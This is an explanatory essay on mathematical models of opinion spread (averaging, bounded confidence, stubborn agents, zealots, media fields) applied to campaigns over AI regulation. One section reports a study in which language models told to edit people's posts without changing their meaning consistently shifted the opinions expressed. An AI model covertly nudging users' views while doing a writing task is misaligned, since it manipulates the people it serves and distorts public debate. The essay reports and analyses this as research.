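Suppose people stand in a large circle, and each knows the two nearest people on each side. Each person will call their representative about AI rules once two of their contacts have. If two neighbours call, the next person along knows both and calls too. The person after that now knows two callers, and so calling spreads round the whole circle. A single friendship across the circle doesn't speed this up, because the person at the far end knows only one caller. News would cross that friendship immediately, because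 people can learn it from one contact. If everyone instead had four contacts scattered at random, the first two callers would probably have no friend in common, so nobody else would call.

Clustered communities thus slow agreement when people average their contacts' opinions, but help complex contagion, in which people need to hear from several contacts before they act. In a later online experiment by Centola, people joined a health forum more readily when their network was clustered, which supports the second effect. This suggests that an AI campaign could spread news of a bill by advertising widely, but would get more phone calls by recruiting several people in the same union branch or parent group. It would take a separate experiment to learn whether support for AI rules itself spreads from one contact or needs several.

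### When people ignore distant opinions

In DeGroot's model, the further a friend's opinion is from an agent's own, the more it moves the agent. If an agent at 40 gives a friend a weight of one quarter, a friend at 60 moves it 5 points and a friend at 100 moves it 15. Bounded-confidence models instead assume that agents ignore opinions too far from their own. In the version by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues (2000), two agents meet at random and move towards each other only if their opinions differ by less than a set threshold. With a threshold of 25, agents at 40 and 60 might both move to 50, but agents at 40 and 70 would not move.

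In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version (2002), every agent moves to the average of all the opinions within the threshold, including its own. Suppose six agents start at 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 and 90. With a threshold of 25, the first three influence only one another and settle permanently at 20, while the other three settle at 80, even though every agent was willing to compromise with at least one other. With a threshold of 40, the agents at 30 and 70 are just close enough to influence each other. They move towards the middle, the others gradually follow, and after five rounds all six are at 50.

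A small change in tolerance can therefore produce a completely different outcome. A campaign would also benefit from moderate messengers, because someone with an opinion of 40 and a tolerance of 25 would ignore an activist at 90 but move towards a neighbour at 60. Under DeGroot's rule the activist would have more effect, so an experiment that randomly varied how extreme a message was could help decide between the models.

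Existing experiments count against the strict cut-off in bounded confidence models, where people ignore views too far from their own. In studies by Battiston and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues, people often moved towards arguments that opposed their starting view. However, the researchers paid them to read or listen, whereas in ordinary life people can ignore such arguments. Bounded confidence may therefore be a better description of whom people choose to listen to than of how they respond to what they hear. Giachini and colleagues' lobbying model makes a milder assumption, confirmation bias, under which people give unwelcome messages less weight instead of none.

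### Do people really average?

An ideal Bayesian reasoner would work out where each opinion came from and count each piece of evidence once. In DeGroot's model, people average their friends' opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. If three friends have all seen the same Leading the Future advertisement, a person in this model treats their shared view as three separate opinions.

Laboratory experiments mostly find that people behave more like averagers. Golub and Jackson describe one by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, in which people in small networks received information and saw others' guesses. Repeated averaging described their behaviour better than more sophisticated rules. Corazzini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In an earlier experiment by Choi, Gale and Kariv, which Jackson and Golub summarise, people in three-person networks reasoned fairly well in some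 situations but struggled with repeated observations and indirect information of uncertain origin.

Mobius, Phan and Szeidl found some evidence that people avoid counting the same information twice when each piece is labeled with its source. A campaign's opponents could use this by pointing out when several apparently separate sources are repeating one group's claim.

These experiments asked people to work out answers the researchers already knew. Participants had no party loyalties to defend and little reason to distrust one another, so the results are better evidence of how people handle information than of how they settle a dispute over values. The averaging model also assumes that everyone starts with an opinion, so it has no starting value for the many Americans who are unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead on AI regulation.

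In *Does Homophily Predict Consensus Times?*, Golub and Jackson (2012) simulated the averaging process on friendship networks recorded in American high schools. Their earlier paper reports that homophily predicted the speed of agreement well in simulations on more than eighty such networks. This supports their calculation of how network structure affects speed, but because the students' opinions were simulated, it can't show that real students form opinions by averaging.

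*The Dynamics of Networks and Homophily* (Jackson, Nei and colleagues, 2022) followed friendships and study partnerships among university students for several years. Friends were somewhat alike in characteristics that can change, such as study habits, altruism and willingness to take risks, but the study found little evidence that they grew more alike over time. Students seem to have chosen similar friends more than they influenced their friends. Political opinions may be easier to change than altruism, but the result suggests that agreement within a group does not prove that its members were persuaded. If members of a parents' group all want stricter AI rules, they may have joined because they already held that view.

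None of these studies measured who listens to whom in the debate over AI rules. To link people's positions in a network to changes in their opinions on those rules, researchers would need to map people's contacts, ask for their opinions at least twice, and send a message to a few people chosen at random. They could then see whether those people's contacts also changed their opinions.

### A billion simulated people

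Some researchers have tried using language models to play the simulated people instead of writing rules for their behavior by hand. The largest such attempt, *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025), simulated how the claim "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment" would spread.

Each agent had a profile with details such as age, education and country. The profiles came from a pool of 10,000 that the researchers built from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The 200 million best-connected agents were "influencers". The other 800 million started with a random opinion: agree, disagree or neutral. In each of 100 rounds, 1% of the influencers tried to persuade all the ordinary agents linked to them. Influence ran only from influencers to ordinary agents, so the influencers kept their starting opinions.

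When half the influencers agreed with the claim and half were neutral, the population moved clearly towards agreement. When half disagreed and half were neutral, it moved towards neutrality instead of disagreement. With random influencers, it drifted slightly towards agreement. Guan and colleagues conclude that the ordinary agents had a built-in tendency to accept the claim. But those agents started with random opinions, so the tendency must have come from how the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, simulated the responses of people with such profiles. The simulation can't show whether real people share this tendency.

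Using a billion agents doesn't solve this problem. Running Gemini for every conversation would have cost too much, so the researchers collected about 400,000 of its responses for each topic and trained a much smaller model to imitate them. They stored that model's answers for every combination of two profiles and two opinions. Each profile appeared about 100,000 times in the population, and every copy with the same opinion reacted identically to the same kind of influencer. On another claim, that the Earth is flat, five runs of a billion agents each differed by less than 0.01%. All five used the same stored answers, so their agreement doesn't show whether those answers were right.

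The imitation introduced further errors. The researchers compared the most accurate versions of five candidate models on the unemployment claim, and the rates at which these changed agents' opinions differed from Gemini's by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points. They chose the type with the smallest gap. Results also varied by language. On a claim about short videos and attention spans, agents changed their opinions in 30% of conversations in Chinese and 25% in French.

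In a smaller simulation of 1,000 agents by the same team, opinions stayed widely spread when agents had about six contacts each or fewer, but drew closer together when they had about 54. This result and Golub and Jackson's finding that extra contacts don't speed up averaging can both be right, because having more contacts means hearing more messages only in the simulation. There, each speaker's message went to all of its contacts, so an agent with 54 contacts would hear roughly nine times as many messages as one with six. In Golub and Jackson's model, every agent updates once a round however many contacts it has.

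Guan and colleagues say that their results are hypotheses to test on people, not evidence about real societies. One worth testing is that prominent sceptics can more easily make people unsure about AI job losses than convince them that the losses won't happen. An experiment with a few thousand people could test this.

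## What people who never change their minds do to everyone else

In DeGroot's averaging model, people who can all influence one another nearly always end up agreeing. Arguments about regulation rarely end in agreement, and one likely reason is that people hold on to part of their own view while they listen. In the 1990s, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added this tendency to the model.

### The pull of a starting opinion

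In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each agent mixes what it hears with the opinion it started with:

next opinion = susceptibility × average of opinions heard + (1 − susceptibility) × starting opinion.

For all agents at once, the rule is

x(t+1) = S W x(t) + (I − S) x(0).

W and x(t) mean the same as in DeGroot's model, and x(0) lists the starting opinions. S is a table with the agents' susceptibilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the same except that its diagonal entries are all ones. An agent with a susceptibility of 1 averages as in DeGroot's model, while one with a susceptibility of 0 is a stubborn agent and never changes its opinion.

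Suppose two friends listen only to each other. They start at 20 and 80 on the usual scale, and each has a susceptibility of 0.5. After one round both are at 50, and a pollster might conclude that they agree. In the next round each averages the 50 they hear with their starting opinion, and they move to 35 and 65. They then move to 42.5 and 57.5 and eventually settle at 40 and 60. Higher susceptibility narrows the final gap but doesn't close it.

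| Susceptibility of both friends | Where they settle | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 and 70 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 40 and 60 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 46.7 and 53.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.95 | 49.2 and 50.8 | 1.5 |

To find the resting state, suppose that opinions have stopped changing, so that x = S W x + (I − S) x(0). Moving both terms in x to the left gives (I − S W) x = (I − S) x(0), and therefore

x = (I − S W)⁻¹ (I − S) x(0).

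The exponent −1 means an inverse, which is like division but for tables of numbers. According to *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* (2024), opinions reach this state if every agent either is at least partly attached to its starting opinion or is connected to an agent that is.

Each agent's resting opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions (*Intransigence or compromise*, 2026). Unlike in DeGroot's model, the weights differ from person to person, so people settle on different opinions. With a susceptibility of 0.5, each friend eventually gives two-thirds of the weight to their own starting opinion and one-third to the other's. They can talk for years without getting any closer, because the same pull toward their starting opinions follows every conversation.

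*Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, treats the starting opinion as a private view and x(t) as the opinion a person expresses. This suggests another reason why persuasion fades. Suppose the friends have settled at 40 and 60, and an advertisement moves the first friend's expressed opinion to 50 without changing her private view. One round later she is at 40 and her friend is at 65, and after another round she is at 42.5 and he is at 60. The disturbance halves every round. If the advertisement had moved her private view from 20 to 30, the two would have settled at about 47 and 63 and stayed there.

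These cases would look the same in a survey taken the day after the advertisement. The chatbots' effect faded over ten months, which is consistent with a change that left most private views intact, but equally consistent with ordinary forgetting. A person's private view may also come from something other than their first opinion. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) mentions the media as a possible source.

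### Two citizens between two stubborn neighbours

The effect of stubborn agents is easiest to see when everyone else is fully open to influence. Suppose four people stand in a line, with a stubborn opponent of new rules at one end, whose opinion is 0, and a stubborn supporter at the other, whose opinion is 100. The two citizens between them repeatedly adopt the average of their neighbours' opinions. Once their opinions stop changing, the citizen next to the opponent holds half the other citizen's value, and the citizen next to the supporter holds 50 plus half the other's. Only 33⅓ and 66⅔ satisfy both conditions. Neither condition depends on the citizens' starting opinions, so they settle at these values whether they begin at 90 and 10 or both at 50.

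If the second citizen gains another stubborn opponent as a contact and weights his three contacts equally, the citizens settle at 20 and 40. The first citizen drops 13 points without meeting the new opponent.

A random walk gives the same numbers. It starts at a citizen, moves to one of the current person's contacts at random, and stops when it reaches a stubborn agent. In the original line, a walk from the first citizen goes straight to the opponent half the time. Otherwise it goes to the second citizen, then moves to the supporter or back to the first citizen with equal probability. The chance p of ending at the supporter therefore satisfies p = ¼ + ¼p, so p is one-third. A one-third chance of 100 and a two-thirds chance of 0 average to 33, which is the first citizen's resting opinion. With the extra opponent, the chance of ending at the supporter falls to 20% from the first citizen and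 40% from the second.

Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) prove in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* that this reading holds for any network in which every citizen has a path to a stubborn agent. A walk also works for people who are only partly stubborn. Each time it reaches a person, it stops there with a probability of one minus that person's susceptibility, and that person's starting opinion then counts towards the average. For the two friends above, a walk that starts at the first friend also ends at her in two-thirds of cases.

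The walk shows why having many like-minded contacts offers a citizen limited protection from opponents' influence. She may know no opponents personally and still end up close to their position if most paths out of her circle lead to them.

### Opinions that never settle

So far we have assumed that everyone listens to all their contacts in every round. Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume that people meet one other person at a time, at random. People become more supportive after talking to a supporter and less supportive after talking to an opponent, so opinions keep changing for as long as both stubborn agents keep talking.

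In their simplest example, one citizen meets an opponent at 0 and a supporter at 100 equally often, and each time moves halfway towards the person she meets. In the long run she is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Her average over time is 50, and her typical distance from it (the standard deviation) is 29 points. If she moved only a tenth of the way each time, the average would still be 50, but the typical distance would fall to 11. In the line with two citizens, the individual opinions also keep fluctuating, while their averages over time approach 33 and 67. *Gossips and Prejudices* (2013), which models random meetings too, also finds that averages over time match the expected opinions.

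A citizen like this might answer 30 in one survey and 70 in the next even if no campaign has changed anything. If different people's swings were unrelated, the average of a large sample would barely move. A stable poll can therefore hide a lot of individual movement, and a person who changes sides between two surveys may not have seen a persuasive new argument.

The shape of the network matters too. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two communities of six, each including one stubborn agent. Everyone knows everyone else in their own community, and one friendship connects the two communities. With the stubborn agents at 0 and 100, the two people who share that friendship average 20 and 80, while the other ordinary members average 10 in one community and 90 in the other. If each community had 500 members, those ordinary averages would be about 0.2 and 99.8. Larger communities end up further apart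 because a single friendship has less influence, whereas without stubborn agents, plain averaging would slowly bring them together.

In large networks where people mix quickly and have relatively few links to those who never change their minds, nearly everyone holds about the same average opinion over the long run. People can still disagree at any given moment, because each person's opinion can fluctuate separately around that average.

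### Yes-or-no opinions and a handful of zealots

Some choices leave no room for compromise. A legislator votes for or against a bill, and a poll may offer only two answers. Researchers often represent such choices with the voter model, in which agents copy one another's opinions instead of averaging them. The computer picks an agent at random, and that agent adopts the answer of a randomly chosen contact. Stubborn agents, called zealots, keep their own answer when picked.

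The word "zealot" has not always meant someone who never changes their mind. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the zealots the physicist Mauro Mobilia studied in 2003 only tended to favour one opinion. In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007), zealots never change their opinion.

If everyone can meet everyone else, the long-run average depends only on the ratio of zealots:

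average share in favour = zealots in favour ÷ all zealots.

With 30 zealots (people who never change their minds) for a bill and 10 against, support averages 75% in the long run, whatever the rest of the population thought at the start. This is because each voter copied her answer from someone who had copied someone else, and so on back to a zealot. Three-quarters of the zealots are in favour, so three-quarters of these chains lead back to one who is. If all the zealots are on one side, everyone eventually joins them, according to *Breaking coexistence* (2025).

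The variation in support around the average depends on the number of zealots and hardly at all on the size of the population. The next table applies Mobilia and colleagues' formula to equal numbers of zealots on each side, in a population far larger than the number of zealots.

| Zealots on each side | Typical distance from 50% support | Range that contains support 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
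| 1 | 29 points | 3% to 98% |
| 5 | 15 points | 21% to 79% |
| 50 | 5 points | 40% to 60% |
| 200 | 2.5 points | 45% to 55% |

In the model, fifty zealots on each side could thus keep a city of a million from ever forming a lasting majority above 60%. It is easy to read too much into this result, because the same formulas show that a few zealots shift opinion slowly. Average support gets halfway to its long-run level in about 0.69 × population ÷ zealots rounds, where a round gives each person one chance, on average, to copy someone. With 10 zealots among 1,000 people, that is 69 rounds. With 10 among a million, it is 69,000 rounds, or 190 years if people copy someone once a day, which is far longer than a campaign over the FRONTIER Act would last.

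In a large population, it also matters less than it seems that zealots prevent consensus. Even without them, the time to reach consensus in this model grows in proportion to the number of people, so a million people would stay divided for a very long time.

Zealots' location can also weaken their influence. Mobilia and colleagues simulated voters on a grid with one zealot for each side. When the zealots were far apart, support spread over a wide range. When they were next to each other, their effects mostly cancelled out, and the population was often close to full agreement on one side or the other. Two campaigners who argue only with each other may have little influence on anyone else.

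### Where one more stubborn voice matters most

A campaign that can place one committed person in a network has to choose whom that person will talk to. The table shows how much this choice matters in the line of four people. It gives the citizens' resting opinions after one of them gains an extra stubborn contact, assuming each citizen weights all contacts equally.

| Extra stubborn contact | First citizen | Second citizen | Change in their average |
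|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 67 | – |
| Opponent for the first citizen | 20 | 60 | −10 |
| Opponent for the second citizen | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Supporter for the first citizen | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Supporter for the second citizen | 40 | 80 | +10 |

Each side gains twice as much by talking to the citizen who hears mainly from the other side as by talking to the one who already hears mainly from its own. A second supporter mostly repeats the first one's influence. However, the calculation assumes that people give a newcomer the same weight as an old friend. Someone surrounded by opponents of regulation may trust a safety advocate less, and the advocate could then gain more by talking to the citizen who already hears from supporters.

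Well-connected people are often good candidates too. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, recommend them when a few people have very many contacts and most have few. Acemoglu and colleagues give an extreme case, in which everyone else knows only the person at the centre. If she is a stubborn opponent, all the ordinary members end up at 0, even with a stubborn supporter at the edge. If she is an ordinary member and the stubborn supporter and opponent are both at the edge, the ordinary members end up at 50.

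A person's influence depends on who else influences their contacts, as well as on how many contacts they have. *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013) uses a measure that takes this into account. It assumes that all existing stubborn agents hold opinion 0, fixes one more person's opinion at the top of the scale, and calculates how far everyone else's opinions rise. Yildiz and colleagues have studied the same problem, choosing whom to make stubborn, in the voter model.

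Hunter and Zaman looked for the best Twitter users to expose to a new stubborn agent in order to raise average opinion. They used networks of 104,755 users who discussed Brexit and 40,456 who discussed the Gilets Jaunes protests in France. Their method picks one target at a time, always the user who would raise the average most. Because a target adds no more when picked later than it would have earlier, they could prove that the final result is at least 63% of the best possible one. To save time, they searched only the 1,000 users with the highest influence scores. The method still did better than choosing users by follower count or by how often they posted.

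Hunter and Zaman calculate that an agent with 100 well-chosen targets would move 1,197 users in the Brexit network and 403 in the French network across the middle of the opinion scale, or about 1.5% and 1% of the users they considered open to persuasion. No one tested this by placing an agent in a network and measuring whether opinions changed. They also classed users as stubborn if a program rated their average tweet as extreme, without checking whether those users ever changed their minds. Their counts of stubborn Brexit users range from about 7,700 to 23,705 in the same paper, so the exact gains are not very reliable. Their finding that follower counts are a poor guide to choosing targets is probably more reliable, because it rests on a comparison within the same networks. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents*, the published version, assumes that opinions have already settled.

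### A stubborn neighbour that everyone shares

A language model can also act as a stubborn agent. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to improve or draft people's posts on contested topics, such as gun control and nuclear power, while keeping the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, usually in a consistent direction on each topic.

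Tsirtsis and colleagues put such an editor into the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In their simplest version, the editor moves every post a fixed share of the way towards one opinion, so it acts like an invisible neighbour who never changes position. Suppose everyone starts at 50 with a susceptibility of 0.8, and the editor moves each post a tenth of the way towards 70. A post at 50 then reads as 52. Readers move up slightly and write stronger posts, which the editor moves up too. The population settles at 55.7, nearly three times the shift from a single edit. With a susceptibility of 0.5, it settles at 51.8, slightly less than the shift from a single edit, so there is no amplification.

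AI regulation was not among the topics, and the language models could affect it in either direction. The network results come from calculations and simulations, not from tracking users' opinions.

### Growing more stubborn with time

People may start out undecided about AI rules and become harder to move as they hear more. Hunter and Zaman represent this by letting the weight a person gives to each new post shrink over time. In their model, opinions often still settle where they would have if that weight had stayed constant. Where they settle then depends only on the network and its stubborn agents, not on which messages came first.

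The effect of people who never change their minds depends on how quickly everyone else becomes less responsive to new posts. Suppose a citizen at 70 sees only posts from an opponent who stays at 0. If she gives the first post a weight of one-half, the next one-third, then one-quarter and so on, she is at 7 after nine posts and 0.7 after 99, and the influence of her starting opinion eventually disappears. If the weights are instead one-quarter, one-ninth, one-sixteenth and so on, she is at 38.5 after nine posts and never falls below 35, half her starting opinion, however long the opponent continues.

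As she sees more posts, the total of the weights grows past any limit in the slower case but stays below 1 in the faster case. Hunter and Zaman prove that starting opinions don't affect the expected result if everyone's weights add up without limit. Slow hardening also stops the endless swings that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, provided the weights still shrink fast enough. A person who averages all the posts she has seen moves less with each new one. Under some further conditions, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of time, so halving it takes four times as long.

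Hunter and Zaman cite research showing that political views change most in early adulthood, but we can't tell from that how quickly views on a new issue harden. Whoever first defines frontier AI regulation for the public could keep a lasting advantage if views harden within weeks, but continued campaigning matters more than being first if they take years.

### Who is stubborn in the AI debate?

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that stubborn agents might represent leaders, political parties or media sources. The description fits some campaigners in the AI debate fairly well over a single election. Leading the Future decides what to tell voters in its advertisements, and voters' conversations with each other don't change that. An executive whose company would pay for audits has a lasting reason to oppose them, and an advocate who has spent years on catastrophic risk is unlikely to abandon the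 subject. Steve Scalise would also be a stubborn agent for as long as he insists on overriding state laws.

Others have changed position too much to be modelled as fixed. Anthropic's demands changed between February and July 2026, and Lori Trahan's position on preemption changed between July and November, so a model that held either of them at one point on the scale would have been wrong within months. Both moved towards stricter rules and could have shifted some of their audience in the same direction.

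A politician who reads polls is better represented as partly susceptible, which also changes other people's opinions. If the supporter at 100 in the original line has a susceptibility of 0.2, the second citizen can influence her a little. She settles at 92, and the citizens settle at 31 and 62 instead of 33 and 67. The opponent gains ground just by being less flexible than the supporter. In reality, voters may trust a flexible politician more and give her opinion more weight, which could reverse the effect. The model leaves this out because its influence weights don't depend on how anyone behaves.

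Whether someone counts as stubborn also depends on how quickly the audience reacts. In the four-person line, the gap between the citizens' opinions and their final values roughly halves each round, so the people at the ends need to hold their positions for only a few rounds. In the voter model, ten zealots among a million people would have to hold theirs for centuries. An organisation that keeps one message for six months could therefore act as a stubborn agent among close friends but as a passing disturbance in the whole country. Unlike stubborn agents, the paid lobbyists in Giachini and colleagues' model have a budget that runs out.

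### Tests on real groups

The Friedkin–Johnsen model has more experimental support than most models of opinion. The 2017 tutorial reports that experiments have validated it for small and medium-sized groups, and Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments with people and studies of real-world data. This evidence supports its central assumption that people average others' opinions while staying attached to their own.

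How strongly a small-group experiment supports the model depends on what the researchers measured. For a group of four, the model has up to 12 free influence weights and four susceptibilities, but a single discussion produces only four final opinions, so the model can fit almost any outcome. A demanding test has to measure the weights separately, or estimate them from one discussion and use them to predict another. Members of a small group also know who is in the discussion and hear everyone in it, unlike voters following a national dispute.

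The evidence for zealots in large populations is much weaker. Mobilia and colleagues compared their simulations with American presidential elections from 1876 to 2004, leaving out those with strong third candidates. The winner's share stayed between 47.8% and 61.05%, and the simulated results could look broadly similar. But the researchers were free to choose the number of zealots and how much simulated time counted as a year. Two parties that adjust their platforms after each defeat would also produce close elections, even if every voter were open to changing sides.

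## Mass messages modelled as an outside force

Television, advertising and national news reach many people at once. Modellers often represent this influence as an external field. The term comes from physics, where a magnet's field pushes all the atoms in a piece of iron in one direction. In a model of opinion, the field pushes every agent towards a message while the agents also influence one another.

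### A campaign that everyone hears

In the simplest version, each person gives a weight h to a message at position m and the rest to their contacts:

next opinion = (1 − h) × average of contacts' opinions + h × m.

This is DeGroot's averaging rule with one extra agent, whom everyone listens to and who never changes position. In a linear model, an external field is therefore equivalent to one such stubborn agent. If nobody else is stubborn, everyone's opinion ends up at m, however small h is.

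A second campaign adds a second stubborn agent. Once everyone holds the same opinion x and it has stopped changing, x = (1 − h₁ − h₂)x + h₁m₁ + h₂m₂. Solving for x gives

x = (h₁m₁ + h₂m₂) ÷ (h₁ + h₂).

Suppose a safety campaign has a weight of 0.03 and argues for 100 on the usual scale, while an industry campaign has a weight of 0.01 and argues for 0. Opinion settles at (0.03 × 100 + 0.01 × 0) ÷ 0.04 = 75. Each round removes 4% of the remaining distance, so a population that starts at 50 takes about 17 rounds to get halfway there, to 62.5.

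The ratio of the weights determines where opinion settles, and their sum determines how fast it gets there. With weights of 0.003 and 0.001, opinion still settles at 75, but covering half the distance takes 173 rounds, and Congress might have voted long before then. A message for 100 that moves someone from 50 to 52 has a weight of 0.04, because it covers 2 of the 50 points between 50 and 100. The same message would move someone at 90 by only 0.4 points.

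The campaigns move opinion much less when people stay attached to their starting opinions, and the effect doesn't last. If everyone starts at 50 and keeps giving that opinion a weight of 0.2, it acts as a third stubborn source, and the same two campaigns raise opinion only to 13 ÷ 0.24, or about 54. When the campaigns stop, opinion returns to 50. Without that attachment, opinion would rise to 75 and stay there after the campaigns stopped, because nothing would pull it back.

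*The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result: adding outside media has the same effect as adjusting and reweighting people's starting opinions. It also shows how much the effect of a source depends on its position staying fixed. Suppose 1,000 people start at an average of 50. Each has nine contacts and gives equal weight to their own starting opinion, to each contact and to a news source at 60. If the source never changes its position, the average rises to 55. If the source updates its opinion as everyone else does, the average can rise by no more than 0.06 points, because the source is then only one of 1,001 participants and its audience moves its opinion back towards theirs.

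In their model of two rival sources, each person follows only one. If 60% of the people above follow a source at 60 and the rest follow one at 40, the average settles at 51. With equal audiences, the average doesn't move. This model may fit loyal viewers of rival news channels. The earlier formula, in which everyone hears both campaigns, is a better fit for voters who see both sides' advertisements about AI.

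### How conformity creates a threshold

Under these linear rules, a slightly stronger campaign always produces a slightly different result. Sudden changes become possible when people choose between two positions and prefer to be on the more popular side. Researchers usually represent this by adapting the Ising model of magnets, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of the field, describes early work by Weidlich and later Ising adaptations in which agents tend to adopt the most common opinion around them.

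In the simplest version, called mean-field, everyone responds to the average opinion of the whole population:

m = tanh((Jm + h) / T).

The letter m now stands for the average opinion instead of the message. It is 1 if everyone supports strict rules and −1 if everyone opposes them, so 0.5 means that 75% are in favour. J is the pressure to conform. The campaign's strength is h, which is positive for a campaign in favour and negative for one against. T is individual randomness, which covers the personal reasons people differ from the crowd. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps m between −1 and 1. Using tanh follows from assuming that each person is in favour with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(Jm + h)/T)), which is one half for a person under no pressure from either side.

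When J is no larger than T, opinion responds smoothly. With J/T = 0.5, support settles at 50% without a campaign, falls to 30% under an opposing campaign of strength 0.22T, and returns to 50% when the campaign stops. When J is larger than T, conformity alone can sustain a majority. With J/T = 1.5 and no campaign, support is stable at either 93% or 7%. The table shows where support settles after each change in a population that starts with 93% in favour.

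| Campaign at each stage | Strength | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93% |
| Opponents begin | 0.10T against | 90% |
| Opponents spend more | 0.20T against | 82% |
| Opponents spend slightly more again | 0.22T against | 4% |
| Opponents stop | 0 | 7% |
| Supporters respond | 0.20T in favour | 18% |
| Supporters spend slightly more | 0.22T in favour | 96% |

The first 0.20T of opposing effort lowers support by 11 points, and another 0.02T eliminates the majority. The exact threshold comes from rearranging the equation as h/T = artanh(m) − 1.5m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For a population that is mostly in favour, the right-hand side has a minimum of −0.208, at m = 0.577, or 79% support. If the opposing campaign is stronger than 0.208T, no such majority can satisfy the equation. When the opponents stop, conformity maintains the new majority as it did the old one, so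 supporters must pass a threshold of their own to win it back. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

A campaign also has to last long enough. Suppose the average moves each round to the value on the right-hand side of the equation. With an opposing campaign of 0.22T, 76% are still in favour after 20 rounds and 62% after 30, and the majority disappears in round 32. If the campaign runs out of money just before then, support climbs back to 93% and the campaign has no lasting effect.

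The J/T value of 1.5 is only an example, and the threshold depends heavily on it. In Annenberg's 2026 survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If conformity alone held support at that level, J/T would be about 1.05, and a campaign of strength 0.007T could reverse the majority, a thirtieth of the strength needed at 1.5. But these respondents may each have their own reasons, in which case there may be no threshold, and a single poll isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

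### What a threshold would look like in real opinion

The clearest sign of a threshold would be a majority that changes during a campaign and stays changed after the campaign stops and other conditions return to what they were. The Texas television advertisements did not show this pattern, since the best estimate is that their effect had vanished a week later. We would expect that result if there were no threshold, or if the advertising was too weak to reach one.

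A lasting change in opinion would not be enough to show a threshold, because people might just remember a good argument. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning different amounts of advertising to many similar towns, then stopping the ads and continuing to poll. If there is a threshold, the towns should divide into two groups with few in between, but if people respond smoothly, support should change gradually with the amount of advertising.

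A subtler test is how quickly opinion recovers from a small disturbance. In the example with J/T = 1.5, 39% of the disturbance remains after each round when there is no campaign. Under an opposing campaign of 0.20T, just below the threshold, 87% remains. Opinion in towns near a threshold should therefore take longer to recover from an ordinary news story. Researchers could also estimate the pressure to conform directly, by telling randomly chosen people how many of their neighbours support a rule and seeing whether their own answers change.

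A steep rise in a national poll is much weaker evidence. Opposition to local data centres rose sharply in 2026, but local disputes and news coverage also grew. People responding smoothly to a stronger push could produce the same figures.

### When people choose which side to hear

A threshold can also arise when people don't care about conforming but prefer media that agree with them. *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (Zheng and Porter, 2026) simulates 10,000 agents and two media sources at equal distances from the centre, 50. On each turn, an agent has a 10% chance of hearing from one of the sources instead of another agent. An agent at 50 hears both sources equally often, but an agent at 60 gets 73% of its media messages from the source on its own side.

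If agents are tolerant enough to form a single group, their shared position settles where

opinion = M × tanh(2.5 × opinion).

Opinion and M, the distance of each source from the centre, are both measured on a scale from −1 to 1. This is the mean-field equation without a campaign term, and with people's preference for friendly media in place of conformity. When M is 0.4 or less, the group stays in the centre. When M is larger, which puts the sources outside the range from 30 to 70 on the usual scale, the group drifts towards one of them. With sources at 25 and 75, it settles at about 32 or 68. Two equally matched campaigns would leave opinion at 50 under the linear rule, but here one wins because the group happened to lean its way early on.

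The threshold depends on how selective people are. If they were half as selective, the sources would have to be beyond 10 and 90 before the group moved. Zheng and Porter's formula puts the predicted resting point at 0.385 when M is 0.5, but solving their equation correctly gives about 0.355. They noticed that the formula overshot their simulations, attributed this to their simplifying assumptions and adjusted M by hand. The mistake doesn't affect the threshold, which they derive separately.

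### Extreme messages and lost audiences

In the linear model, a more extreme message always moves opinion more. If the industry campaign in the first example had argued for 40 instead of 0, opinion would have settled at 85, further from what the industry wanted. Under bounded confidence, a more extreme message can move opinion less, because people ignore a message too far from their own view.

Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues (2023), in *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments*, simulated 100 agents who respond to other agents and to media only when the difference in opinion is within a set limit. With a limit of 30 or 40 points and no recommendation algorithm, a single source at one extreme tended to split the population into a group that adopted its position and a group that did not. With a limit of 50 points, everyone eventually adopted it. With a limit of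 40 points, two opposed sources, at 5 and 95, could split a population that would otherwise have reached agreement.

More frequent messages sometimes won fewer people, because they pulled nearby agents away from others whom those agents could have brought within the campaign's reach. Suppose the limit is 30 points and an industry campaign argues for 0. Ann is at 20, within the campaign's reach, and Ben is at 36, outside it. When two agents meet, both move to the midpoint between them, and an agent who hears the campaign moves halfway towards it. If Ann hears the campaign twice before she talks to Ben, she moves to 10 and then to 5. She is now 31 points from Ben and can't influence him. If she talks to him first, both move to 28, within the campaign's reach.

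A moderate message did not reliably prevent division either. A source at 50 gathered a large group around it, but frequent messages from it left small groups at the extremes, for the same reason. Recommendation algorithms that matched agents with similar views increased the number of groups but also protected some agents from a single extreme source.

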